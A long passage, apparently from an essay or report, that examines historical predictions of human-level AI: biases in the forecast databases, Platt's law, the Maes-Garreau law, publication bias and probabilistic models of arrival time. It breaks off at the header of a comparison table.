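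They also mention a cynical explanation. A researcher who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, but nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. This motive would produce a cluster of predictions around twenty years. Sincere forecasters could produce the same cluster, though, so we can't tell from the predicted waits alone why people chose them.

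### The misread column

In 2016, Grace overturned the paper's claim that experts and non-experts predict alike. She noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, and the one for "expert authority" marked exactly 62 entries, the number of experts in the paper.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on personal judgement without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on the judgement of experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, were classed as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, was classed as an expert. Good, Moravec, Brooks, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber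 appeared in both groups, because each had made at least one prediction of each kind. Their entries made up a little over 10% of the data, so the comparison between experts and non-experts was to that extent a comparison of the same people.

The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it does not show that experts predict better. It also means that the 34% is the share among predictions that rested on unexplained expert judgement, and there is little reason to single out that group. Across both groups, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. This combined figure is sounder because it doesn't depend on who was an expert.

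Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, and Grace published the results with her correction. Here "AGI researchers" are AI researchers who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

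The middle column covers a wider range than the paper's 16 to 25 years, so its 36% does not repeat the earlier result. Armstrong concluded that every group except "others" still chose 10 to 25 years more often than other dates. But he called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages suggest that the "others" were only about eight people, one of whom named a date in that range.

The AI researchers fit the joke poorly. They were almost as likely to predict human-level AI in more than 75 years as in 10 to 25 years. The people who fit it best worked on general intelligence, and they may have chosen that field because they thought success was near. AI Impacts found a similar split in predictions made since 2000, where the median AI researcher named a date 18 years later than the median AGI researcher. The right correction for the habits of "AI experts" therefore depends on which group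 the forecaster belongs to.

Sotala explained that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding arose before the analysis. But he argued that the paper's broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting dates, rested on other evidence: experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that skill at this task should be very hard to develop.

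The psychological argument is the most useful of the three, because it doesn't depend on the database. According to the research that Armstrong and Sotala summarise, experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. People who predict human-level AI get no such feedback, because the event happens only once and they may retire before the predicted date. They can partly avoid this problem by breaking the question into parts and making short-term predictions along the way. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this but found surprisingly few people doing it.

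Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence because it can't show whether they knew how uncertain they were. If two experts name dates fifty years apart, at least one must be far off, but each may have been giving the middle of a very wide distribution. The spreadsheet records only one year per prediction. The spread does show that nobody should rely on a single expert's date.

### Comparing failed predictions with all predictions

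Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead these failed predictions had placed human-level AI, found an "uncanny similarity" to the other predictions, and concluded that recent forecasters probably had the same biases as the ones who had been wrong.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this reasoning fails. Predictions of a short wait come due sooner, so they are over-represented among the failures. Suppose that in each of three years, one forecaster predicts human-level AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that it has not arrived by the end of 2010.

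| Year of prediction | "Ten years" | "Twenty years" | "Thirty years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

Of the nine predictions, three are for ten years, three for twenty and three for thirty. Of the six that failed, three are for ten years, two for twenty and one for thirty. The failed predictions therefore look more optimistic than the whole set, even though the forecasters never changed their habits.

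If nine more people make predictions in 2010, the full set of eighteen can have the same mix of waits as the failures only if six of the new predictions are "ten years", three are "twenty" and none are "thirty". So when failed predictions resemble all predictions, recent forecasters have probably behaved differently from earlier ones, though Armstrong and Sotala drew the opposite conclusion.

This problem is serious because the typical predicted wait and the typical gap between predictions in the database were both around twenty years. It would be small if the two generations of forecasters had lived a century apart, since nearly all the older predictions would have come due. A fair comparison has to compare early predictions with late ones, whether or not they have failed.

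### Early and late predictions in a smaller database

AI Impacts cleaned the collection before making that comparison. It removed duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, entries gathered in a biased way, and survey summaries that had counted as single predictions. It also removed repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that the original search had missed. This left 65 predictions.

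AI Impacts also replaced the single "median" year with two dates. The first is the earliest year by which a person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to have arrived, and the second is the latest year for which it implies the opposite. The figures below use the first date, which can exaggerate how long people expected to wait. Someone who expects AI by 2020 may say only that it will exist by 2060, and the database then records 2060.

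The median predicted wait was 30 years, which is compatible with a peak at around 20 because many forecasters named much later dates. Whether the wait changed over time matters more. If forecasters had all predicted the same date, the wait would have shrunk by a year with each passing year, and its correlation with the year of the prediction would have been −1. If the joke were right, the predicted date would have moved back by a year each year, and the correlation would have been about zero.

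Later forecasters gave slightly longer waits, but the correlation of 0.13 is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Predicted waits also had similar distributions before and after 2000. At any given distance into the future, the shares of early and late forecasters who expected AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The evidence therefore supports the joke's claim that the predicted wait stays the same somewhat better than its claim that the wait is twenty years.

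But the test is weak, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, while individual forecasters' estimates differed by fifty years or more. If the typical expected date had stayed the same, the wait would have shrunk by up to twenty years over that period, which would be hard to detect among differences that large. The collection also ends before the 2020s, so it can't show whether forecasters have since stopped moving the date back.

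All six predictions from before 1980 had waits shorter than the 30-year median. If early and late forecasters had made predictions in the same way, each early prediction would have had a one-in-two chance of falling below the median, and all six would have had a one-in-64 chance, or 1.6%. This is moderately good evidence that the first forecasters were unusually optimistic. However, the calculation treats the six predictions as independent, and early AI researchers knew each other and shared ideas.

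Michie's 1972 survey suggests that the optimism did not extend to the whole field. AI Impacts puts the survey's median answer at fifty years, the third-longest wait among the eleven surveys it compared. The other ten, all from 2005 or later, commonly had medians of twenty to forty years. The comparison is rough, because Michie's respondents apparently could not choose anything between twenty and fifty years, and some who picked fifty may have expected AI sooner. Still, it doesn't support the idea that researchers in 1972 were generally more optimistic than later ones.

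If the first forecasters were unusually optimistic, their errors are a poor guide to how much to correct a modern forecast. But if the typical predicted wait stayed at about thirty years from the 1980s to the 2010s, the predicted date moved back by roughly thirty years in that time, and the early optimism of Simon and Minsky doesn't explain most of that delay.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

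Another popular theory is that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, when it could save them from death. It goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who gave a talk in Linz in 1993 called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to download their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the two matched for every predictor. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data.

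In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly turned the observation into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. This claim is weaker than Maes's, since a thirty-year-old who predicts AI in ten years satisfies Kelly's law without placing its arrival near the end of their life. Kelly's chart of predictions offers little support even for the weaker claim. Only half of the predictors would live to see the event, even on Kelly's assumption that they would all live to 100.

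Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the 55 had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that date, about ten would have fallen within those five years. Kelly's version fit the data no better. When Sotala assumed that people live to 80, 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 fell after it.

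The predictors' ages provide another test. If people's predictions were influenced by wanting AI to arrive just in time for them, a 60-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old, and age would correlate strongly and negatively with predicted wait. In the revised database, the correlation was −0.017, which is almost zero.

Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that downloading a mind could save its owner from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not, so wishful thinking should affect predictions of the two differently. The negative result is mildly encouraging about AI forecasters because it rules out one form of wishful thinking as a strong influence. It is not evidence for or against other forms, such as a researcher's hope that a current project will succeed.

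### Platt's law

A version of the joke with thirty years instead of twenty is called Platt's law. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) states it as the rule that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast's date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that collected the 257 predictions, credits the law to Charles Platt, the writer whose criticism led Vinge to give calendar years.

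Vinge cites the remark as "Private Communication", so it can't be traced further. In his one sentence about it, he reports only a complaint about a run of similar claims. The general rule about every forecast appears in Yudkowsky's essay 28 years later. Yudkowsky also suspects that Vinge chose the "thirty years" in his abstract as a joke at his own expense. If so, one of the best-known examples of the law would be a deliberate reference to it.

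Yudkowsky was using the law to criticise a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. The report estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need and gave a median date of about 2050. His essay is an imaginary dialogue in which his opponents make a good reply: a sound method might give 2050 whenever someone applied it, and the report might just happen to have been written thirty years before that date. One way to test this is to apply the method to the information available in earlier years. If the method is sound, the date should stay roughly the same. If the date keeps getting later as the information gets more recent, then either the method is poor or its users are adjusting it until the answer sounds reasonable. Yudkowsky suspected they were adjusting it, because the report's date depended on an uncertain estimate of how quickly algorithms improve.

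*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a test of the law on the AI Impacts data. Matthew Barnett drew a line on the graph for a constant wait of thirty years, and it seemed to fit. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy objected that people who judge the fit by eye ignore the outliers. Barnett then fitted a regression line to all the data, and it matched the law less well, with recent predictions more than thirty years ahead. When he left out every prediction of a date after 2100, which he said he did "super arbitrarily", the fit improved and the median wait was 25 years.

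Leaving out the late dates favours the law because it hides any tendency for waits to grow. With a cut-off at 2100, a forecaster in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and stay in the data, but one in 2010 could look only 90 years ahead, so the filter shortens recent waits more than early ones. Alexander was undecided about the law. He thought the expected date had moved back by about a year per year when comparing 1960 with the present, but that this was not obviously true after 1980.

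### How an unbiased forecaster can keep saying "twenty years"

Even if every forecaster since 1950 had said "twenty years", this would not prove that they were biased. Consider someone who believes that human-level AI has a constant hazard rate, *p*. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the median wait is twenty years, the yearly chance *p* is about 3.4%, because (1 − *p*)²⁰ must equal 0.5, which makes 1 − *p* about 0.966.

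Suppose that *s* years go by and nothing happens. The chance of waiting at least *n* more years is now

(1 − *p*)ˢ⁺ⁿ / (1 − *p*)ˢ = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The *s* cancels out, so the median is always twenty years away, however long the forecaster has waited. Someone who said "1980" in 1960 will say "2000" in 1980 and "2020" in 2000, without having changed their mind or made an error of reasoning. Radioactive atoms follow the same pattern. An atom of lead-210 has an even chance of decaying within about 22 years, and if it survives, it has the same chance of decaying within the next 22.

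A constant yearly chance makes most sense for someone who thinks AI depends on an insight that could come at any time. Someone who thinks AI mainly requires a known amount of further work or computing power should instead expect the wait to shrink as the work gets done. A constant wait is therefore much more suspicious in a forecast based on hardware trends, like Moravec's, than in one based on a missing idea.

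This defence requires the forecaster to accept a very wide range of dates. With a constant 3.4% chance each year, the 80% interval runs from about 3 to 66 years ahead. Few of the early optimists were that uncertain. Good's 1959 range, for instance, ran only from about 13 to 30 years ahead. A constant yearly chance would put only 28% of the probability in that range, so he can't have had one in mind.

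The forecaster must also explain why the disappointments have not changed the estimate. If the yearly chance really is 3.4%, human-level AI has only a one-in-eight chance of failing to arrive for sixty years. After sixty years without it, someone who had been unsure of the rate should suspect a lower one and predict a longer wait. Progress in the field can offset this by making arrival in the next year seem more likely. A person who said "twenty years" in both 1960 and 2020 might have ignored sixty years of evidence, or might have decided that the progress made up for the delay. AI Impacts therefore treats the similarity of early and late predictions as some evidence that forecasters were not responding to events, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

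## Allowing for missing and unresolved predictions

The claim that past predictions were too early is stronger than a claim about how many years ahead they placed human-level AI, because it requires comparing each predicted date with the actual arrival date. By a demanding threshold, human-level AI has not arrived yet. Critics usually avoid this problem by scoring only the predictions whose dates have passed. That method would find only failures even if the forecasters had been excellent.

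### Why every resolved prediction is too early

Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2040, and ten forecasters have no tendency to predict too early or too late. Five name a date before 2040, five name a later one, and the average is 2040.

| Predicted date | Score at the end of 2026 | Score after arrival in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Failed | 40 years early |
| 2010 | Failed | 30 years early |
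| 2020 | Failed | 20 years early |
| 2025 | Failed | 15 years early |
| 2035 | Open | 5 years early |
| 2045 | Open | 5 years late |
| 2055 | Open | 15 years late |
| 2060 | Open | 20 years late |
| 2070 | Open | 30 years late |
| 2080 | Open | 40 years late |

At the end of 2026, four of the ten predictions have resolved, and all four were too early. A prediction that is too late resolves only when the event happens, so until then a critic could truthfully say that every prediction resolved so far has failed. Waiting another ten years wouldn't help, because by then a fifth prediction will have failed and the other five will still be open.

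The same effect makes sceptics look like good forecasters. Under a demanding definition of human-level AI, someone who knew nothing about computers could have predicted every year from 1956 to 2015 that it would not arrive in the next ten years, and would have been right all 60 times.

A simple correction is to divide the failures by all the predictions, including the open ones. In the example this gives 40%. An unbiased group puts half of its dates before the event, so a share below 50% is compatible with no bias. A share well above 50% means the group tended to predict too early, and later events cannot reduce that share.

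It also helps to score a whole generation of forecasters once all their dates have passed. This is possible for the six predictions from before 1980 in the AI Impacts collection, because each gave a date less than 30 years away and so came due by 2010. Their failure can't be the result of scoring too soon.

### How much of the database has come due

By 2012, 15 of the 95 dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database had passed. The median date was 2030, so at most 47 can have passed by the end of 2026, and the rest are still open. AI Impacts later cut the collection to 65 predictions, and the median under Armstrong's coding was still 2030. Under AI Impacts' own coding, which gives each prediction up to two dates, the medians were 2033 and 2037.

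If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, roughly half of these forecasters will have been too early and half too late. If it arrives in 2060, most will have been too early, many by decades. The size of their bias therefore depends on the arrival date, which is what people hope to estimate from the bias.

The older predictions are more informative because more of their dates have passed. AI Impacts found a median date of 2024 for predictions from before 2000 and 2042 for later ones. If human-level AI is defined by a demanding threshold, at least half of the older predictions were therefore too early. But there are only about 18 of them, and they have little in common. The seven from AI researchers had a median of 1988 and the eight from futurists a median of 2031, partly because the researchers made their predictions earlier. Leaving out the six predictions from before 1980 would make the older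 group's median later. So there is good evidence that the first generation of predictions was biased towards early dates, but little evidence that those from the 1980s and 1990s were.

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* allows a rough check against named works. It covers 21 analyses from 1970 to 2015 that give substantial reasoning as well as a view on timing. Four of them clearly named dates that have now passed:

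- Good's 1970 paper gave the range that ended in 2004.
- Moravec wrote in 1978 that hardware equal to a brain would be cheaply available in ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace.
- Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 that a singularity, or runaway technological acceleration, would come in 2021.
- Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, said in 2007 that it would take less than ten years and probably less than five.

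Vinge's 1993 essay counts as a fifth failure if its deadline is "within thirty years", but it is still open if the deadline is the end of his 2005 to 2030 range. So about 20% of the analyses have failed so far. Some of the open predictions could hardly have failed yet. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff allowed between one and fifty years for a general theory of intelligence and another ten or fifteen for a machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in some professions, so his range runs to 2050.

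### Who publishes a date

The database also leaves out most of what people believed. AI Impacts' *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015) counted about 1,300 known predictions, all but 65 of them from surveys. Someone had a reason to publish each of those 65, and people who expect AI soon have more reasons to publish a date.

Predictions of human-level AI in ten years are more likely to be recorded than predictions of it in a century, partly because they make a more surprising and worrying story. People who are optimistic about a field are also more likely to join it and become the experts whom journalists ask for a date.

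AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a less obvious problem, which arises when people discuss a particular year. If ten authors write books about 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century, the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the other five will have no reason to. Someone who collects predictions from all ten books will find five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

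Collectors can make the problem worse by recording only positive answers. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. It also included several predictions of 70 years from people who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors omitted everyone who chose the other two answers, so the 70-year figure reflected the answer choices more than the group's opinion. AI Impacts has tried to remove such entries.

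This selection affects surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before seeing the questions, answering takes little effort, and respondents' names are not published. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with statements by roughly similar people.

| Survey | Median date in the survey | Median date in similar statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
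| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 conference | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | Within range |
| Klein's online poll | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | Within range |
| AI@50 conference | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | Within range |
| Bainbridge's technology survey | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |

The four measurable differences average about ten years, but they vary a lot and the samples were small. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists 21 participants for the AGI-09 survey and 26 for Bainbridge's. The Kruel interviews also appear on both sides of the comparison, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. But AI Impacts finds a median of 2042 for all statements since 2000 combined, and the six surveys that asked for a 50% date all had medians between 2040 and 2050. These medians differ very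 little, though the two groups contain different mixtures of people. AI Impacts estimates the bias at less than a decade, which seems about right.

Anyone using public statements to estimate what a field believes should therefore add as much as ten years to the predicted dates. It would be a mistake to make the same adjustment to a survey, or to shift a modern survey by the amount that old public statements were early, because part of that error came from who chose to speak. Separately, selection for enthusiasm can also affect surveys, for instance when all the respondents are at a conference on general intelligence. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* puts that effect at around two decades.

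The gap matters most for the early years. Armstrong reduced every group of experts to its median member, so Michie's 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists entered the database as one prediction, with the same weight as a single remark by Minsky. About 39 of the 67 chose an answer that pointed to 2022 or earlier. If each respondent counts equally and the six early public statements are added, about 45 of 73 people, or 62%, were too early on a demanding threshold. That is still a majority, but the rate for the six statements alone is 100%.

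However, counting each person's prediction equally doesn't work as a general rule, because 888 of the 1,300 known predictions come from Klein's informal online poll and would outweigh all the others. It is safer to keep surveys and statements separate and compare predictions only within each group.

Some early sceptics are missing from the database. *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* notes that it has no predictions from before the 1990s with a wait of more than fifty years. People who would now say "in a century or two" tended to say then that AI was impossible, and Armstrong's graph omits them because they gave no date. Including them as predictions of "never" would make the early range of opinion much wider. If the threshold for human-level AI is demanding, none of these predictions could have failed yet, but all of them will fail at once if it arrives.

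### How many independent opinions there are

A long list of predictions is less impressive if the forecasters got their ideas from each other. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by source and assigned 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to the futurists of the 1990s and 23 to the interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make 46, or 71%. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, which would bring the total to 75. It was probably 19.)

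The futurists discussed the singularity and the technological enhancement of humans on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or corresponded with people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But they all answered roughly the same questions within a two-year period, before most of the successes of deep learning.

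The people who compiled the list had ties to the same circle through their contract work for MIRI, whose co-founder Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. Most of Kruel's interviews also appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people who knew machine-learning researchers instead might have collected quite different forecasts.

Statistics offers a way to see how much this matters. Suppose that *n* forecasts all have the same variance, and that the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

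*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, the 18 futurists count as 18 / 9.5, or about two independent people. Recruiting more of them would hardly help, since the result can never rise above 1/*ρ*, which is two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 18 count as fewer than seven. The real correlation is unknown, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a crowd can shrink.

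The six forecasts from before 1980 also count for less. The chance that all six would fall below the median wait was one in 64 if the forecasters were independent. If they amount to two independent opinions, the chance was one in four, which is weak evidence that the first generation was unusual. Their predictions still failed, but it is less certain whether they failed because of something about early AI researchers in general or because a few friends shared a mistake.

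Dependence between predictions calls for less confidence in any average taken from the list, and in any estimate of bias that depends on it. Unlike the tendency of optimists to publish, it doesn't call for moving a forecast earlier or later, because people who share a source may all be too early, too late or right.

### Scoring against a weak and a strong threshold

The scores so far assume a demanding threshold for human-level AI. A weaker threshold changes them a great deal, because by that standard human-level AI has already arrived and every prediction is resolved.

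The next table scores nine predictions, which are not a random sample, against a weak and a strong threshold. The weak threshold is a five-minute, three-player Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. The strong threshold is a machine that can do all human work, which did not exist as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Date named | Weak threshold | Strong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 45 years early | At least 46 years early |
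| Minsky, 1967 | 1992 to 1997 | 28 to 33 years early | At least 29 years early |
| Moravec, 1978 | 1988 | 37 years early | At least 38 years early |
| Waltz, 1988 | About 2037 | 12 years late | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Right | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 2021 | 4 years early | At least 5 years early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | By 2029 | Right | Open |
| Voss, 2007 | By 2017 | 8 years early | At least 9 years early |
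| Legg, 2009 | 2028 | 3 years late | Open |

On the strong threshold, five predictions have failed and none has come true. On the weak threshold, five were too early, two were right and two were too late. The choice of threshold changes the results for the database as a whole even more. If human-level AI arrived in 2025, the median prediction from before 2000 was off by one year, and the median prediction since 2000 was 17 years too late. Someone who accepted the weak threshold would have to conclude that recent forecasters were too pessimistic.

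That conclusion would be too generous to the optimists, because few of them meant a five-minute conversation. Simon wrote about any work a man can do, and Minsky about nearly every compartment of intellect. Vinge and Yudkowsky predicted something well beyond human level, so neither deserves much credit for a chatbot. Kurzweil did name the Turing test, but it is debatable whether a five-minute version satisfies his prediction. A fair scorer would hold each forecaster to the threshold he had in mind, and by that standard Simon and Minsky were wrong by decades.

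Often it is impossible to tell what a predictor would have counted as human-level AI. Grace (2015) observed in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some people use the term for an almost perfect replica of a person, and others for software that can undercut a worker without resembling one. Some require consciousness, and some require that the machine cost no more than a human. Grace suspected that the collected predictions were about different events that could easily happen at quite different times.

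Armstrong's coding mixes these events together because he did not correct the dates predicted for machines weaker or stronger than human-level AI. The two kinds of prediction were about equally common, but their errors cancel out only if the weaker machines arrive about as long before human-level AI as the stronger ones arrive after it, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

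These difficulties also affect forecasts about other subjects. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He looked for existing evaluations, considered scoring old forecasts himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done a large one. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of these approaches.

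Vague wording made some forecasts hard to judge. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much less ambiguous. But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for that number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

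Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Minsky's "I am convinced" can't be reliably turned into a number. Good's "more probable than not" is more precise, but it could mean anything above 50%.

Even a good score means little without a baseline, since anyone can be right by predicting easy things. In a long study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave them fixed sets of answers. If a question had three possible answers, a random guesser would be right a third of the time, and Tetlock could check whether the experts did better. The old AI predictions had no fixed sets of answers. One could compare them with a rule such as "not in the next ten years", but that rule has always been right so far, for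 the reason already given.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies later checked the results. Few of the studies compared methods under controlled conditions, so they can't show why some forecasts did better than others.

It is therefore unclear whether AI forecasters have been worse than other people who look decades ahead. AI Impacts found only weak evidence that they are less informative than forecasters in other messy fields, though it had not measured how accurate those other forecasters are. Tetlock's study may eventually provide a standard of comparison. It included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but by 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy had fallen towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had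 expected from how people cite the result. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023, and the last of the forecasts were due by 2026. The forecasts cover subjects such as elections, defence spending and whether a state will deploy nuclear or biological weapons. Forecasters in these areas can often start from how frequently similar things have happened, which nobody predicting the first human-level AI can do.

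## Turning the record into a probability of late arrival

The argument for late arrival draws on two separate facts. Many forecasters predicted human-level AI by dates that have now passed, which is evidence about how well people forecast. Researchers have also failed to build it in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which most histories treat as the start of the field, and that is evidence about how hard the problem is.

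People easily confuse the failure of past predictions with the absence of human-level AI, since the predictions failed only because AI did not arrive. If Simon and Minsky had kept their predictions to themselves, human-level AI would still be absent today, and the problem would look just as hard. If a thousand of their colleagues had also predicted 1980, the failure of all those predictions would have revealed only one new fact about AI, that nobody had built it by 1980. Someone who lowers the probability of early arrival because AI is absent, and then lowers it again because Simon was wrong, counts the same fact twice. The failed predictions can still justify trusting similar forecasts less.

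The calculations below assume a demanding threshold for human-level AI, since existing AI already meets a weak one. Calculations without a named source are illustrations, and their assumptions are much simpler than the history of the field.

### Comparing a fast and a slow hypothesis

Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of human-level AI counts against early arrival. The odds of one hypothesis over another should be multiplied by the probability of 70 years without human-level AI under the first, divided by the probability under the second.

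Suppose the median remaining wait has always been 20 years on the fast hypothesis and 100 years on the slow one, so that the yearly chance of arrival is constant within each hypothesis. Seventy years is 3.5 times the fast median, so on the fast hypothesis the chance of getting this far without human-level AI was 0.5^3.5, or about 9%. On the slow hypothesis it was 0.5^0.7, or about 62%. The record therefore favours the slow hypothesis by about 7 to 1.

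Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1956 should now give the fast one about a 13% chance. If they had instead thought the fast one ten times as likely as the other, they should still favor it slightly, at odds of 10 to 7.

| Median wait | Chance of 70 years without AI |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% |
| 20 years | 9% |
| 50 years | 38% |
| 100 years | 62% |
| 200 years | 78% |
| 1,000 years | 95% |
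| Never arrives | 100% |

The record is strong evidence against the shortest waits for human-level AI, but it hardly distinguishes between long ones. Its absence so far is only about one and a half times as likely if the median wait is 1,000 years as if it is 100. Anyone who assigns a high probability to arrival after 2200 therefore needs another reason for it.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the fast or the slow hypothesis is true has a falling hazard rate, and so a fat tail, even though each hypothesis has a constant hazard rate and no fat tail. With equal confidence in the two hypotheses in 1956, the average chance of arrival in the next year was about 2%. Now it is about 1%, because the fast hypothesis has lost most of its weight.

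### A fat tail from not knowing the hazard rate

Nobody has a good reason to consider only two hazard rates. Let the hazard rate be *r*, and suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to every possible value. For any particular *r*, the chance of *n* years without AI is e^(−*rn*). Adding this up over all values of *r* gives 1/*n*. The same sum for *n* + *t* years gives 1/(*n* + *t*). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of waiting at least *t* more years after *n* years without success:

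*n* / (*n* + *t*).

With *n* = 70, the chance of waiting at least ten more years is 70/80, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 12.5%. The chance of arrival is about 26% by 2050 and about 51% by 2100. The median further wait always equals the wait so far, so the median arrival date is 2096.

Unlike the forecaster who could say "twenty years" forever, this one does not know the hazard rate and learns about it by waiting. Their estimate of it is 1/*n*, or about 1.4% a year in 2026, and will have halved by 2096 if AI has still not arrived. The tail is very fat, with about 29% of the probability beyond 2196 and about 16% beyond 2396.

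However, giving every rate equal weight is a strange way to express ignorance, because it makes a rate between 1% and 2% a year no more likely than one between 90% and 91%. At the Dartmouth workshop, with *n* = 0, the formula would have assigned zero probability to any wait. Seventy years of failure have removed nearly all the weight from the very high rates, but the forecast still depends on how much weight the forecaster first gave the low ones.

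### The Pareto model and the early dates

In *Predicting AGI* (2013), Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at MIRI, and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, applied the same idea to a different event. They tried to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI required, rather than when AGI would arrive. Their introduction, which MIRI quotes in its announcement, compares this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

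The choice makes sense for a model that assumes we don't know how much work remains. Once that is clear, forecasters can estimate how long the work will take, and the length of the wait so far no longer matters much. But the model therefore estimates when taxiing will start, not when human-level AI will arrive. If taxiing takes ten years, AI arrives by 2050 only if taxiing starts by 2040, and the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule gives that a 17% chance instead of 26%. The model also stops applying once taxiing begins, so it doesn't suit someone who believes that trends in computing power already show roughly how far there is to go.

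Fallenstein and Mennen argued for a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls as a power of the total wait. One of their arguments gets the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an unknown chance from past trials. Another uses stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added together. All of them except the bell curve have power-law tails, which could suit a project made of many parts of unpredictable length.

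Their remaining argument, from dimensional analysis, needs no assumption about hazard rates. Suppose the time already spent is the only relevant length of time anyone knows. Then the chance of waiting another 70 years after 70 must equal the chance someone in 1991 should have assigned to waiting another 35 years after 35. Call this chance *q*. The chance that the total wait grows fourfold is *q*², and eightfold, *q*³. The Pareto distribution is the only one for which these chances are the same from every starting point. The argument does not determine *q*, but a *q* of one half gives the *n* / (*n* + *t*) rule.

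With the median held fixed, a fat-tailed Pareto distribution gives more reason to worry about early arrival, not less. The table compares three distributions, each with a median of 2096. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 25 years.

| Period | Pareto | Constant hazard rate | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
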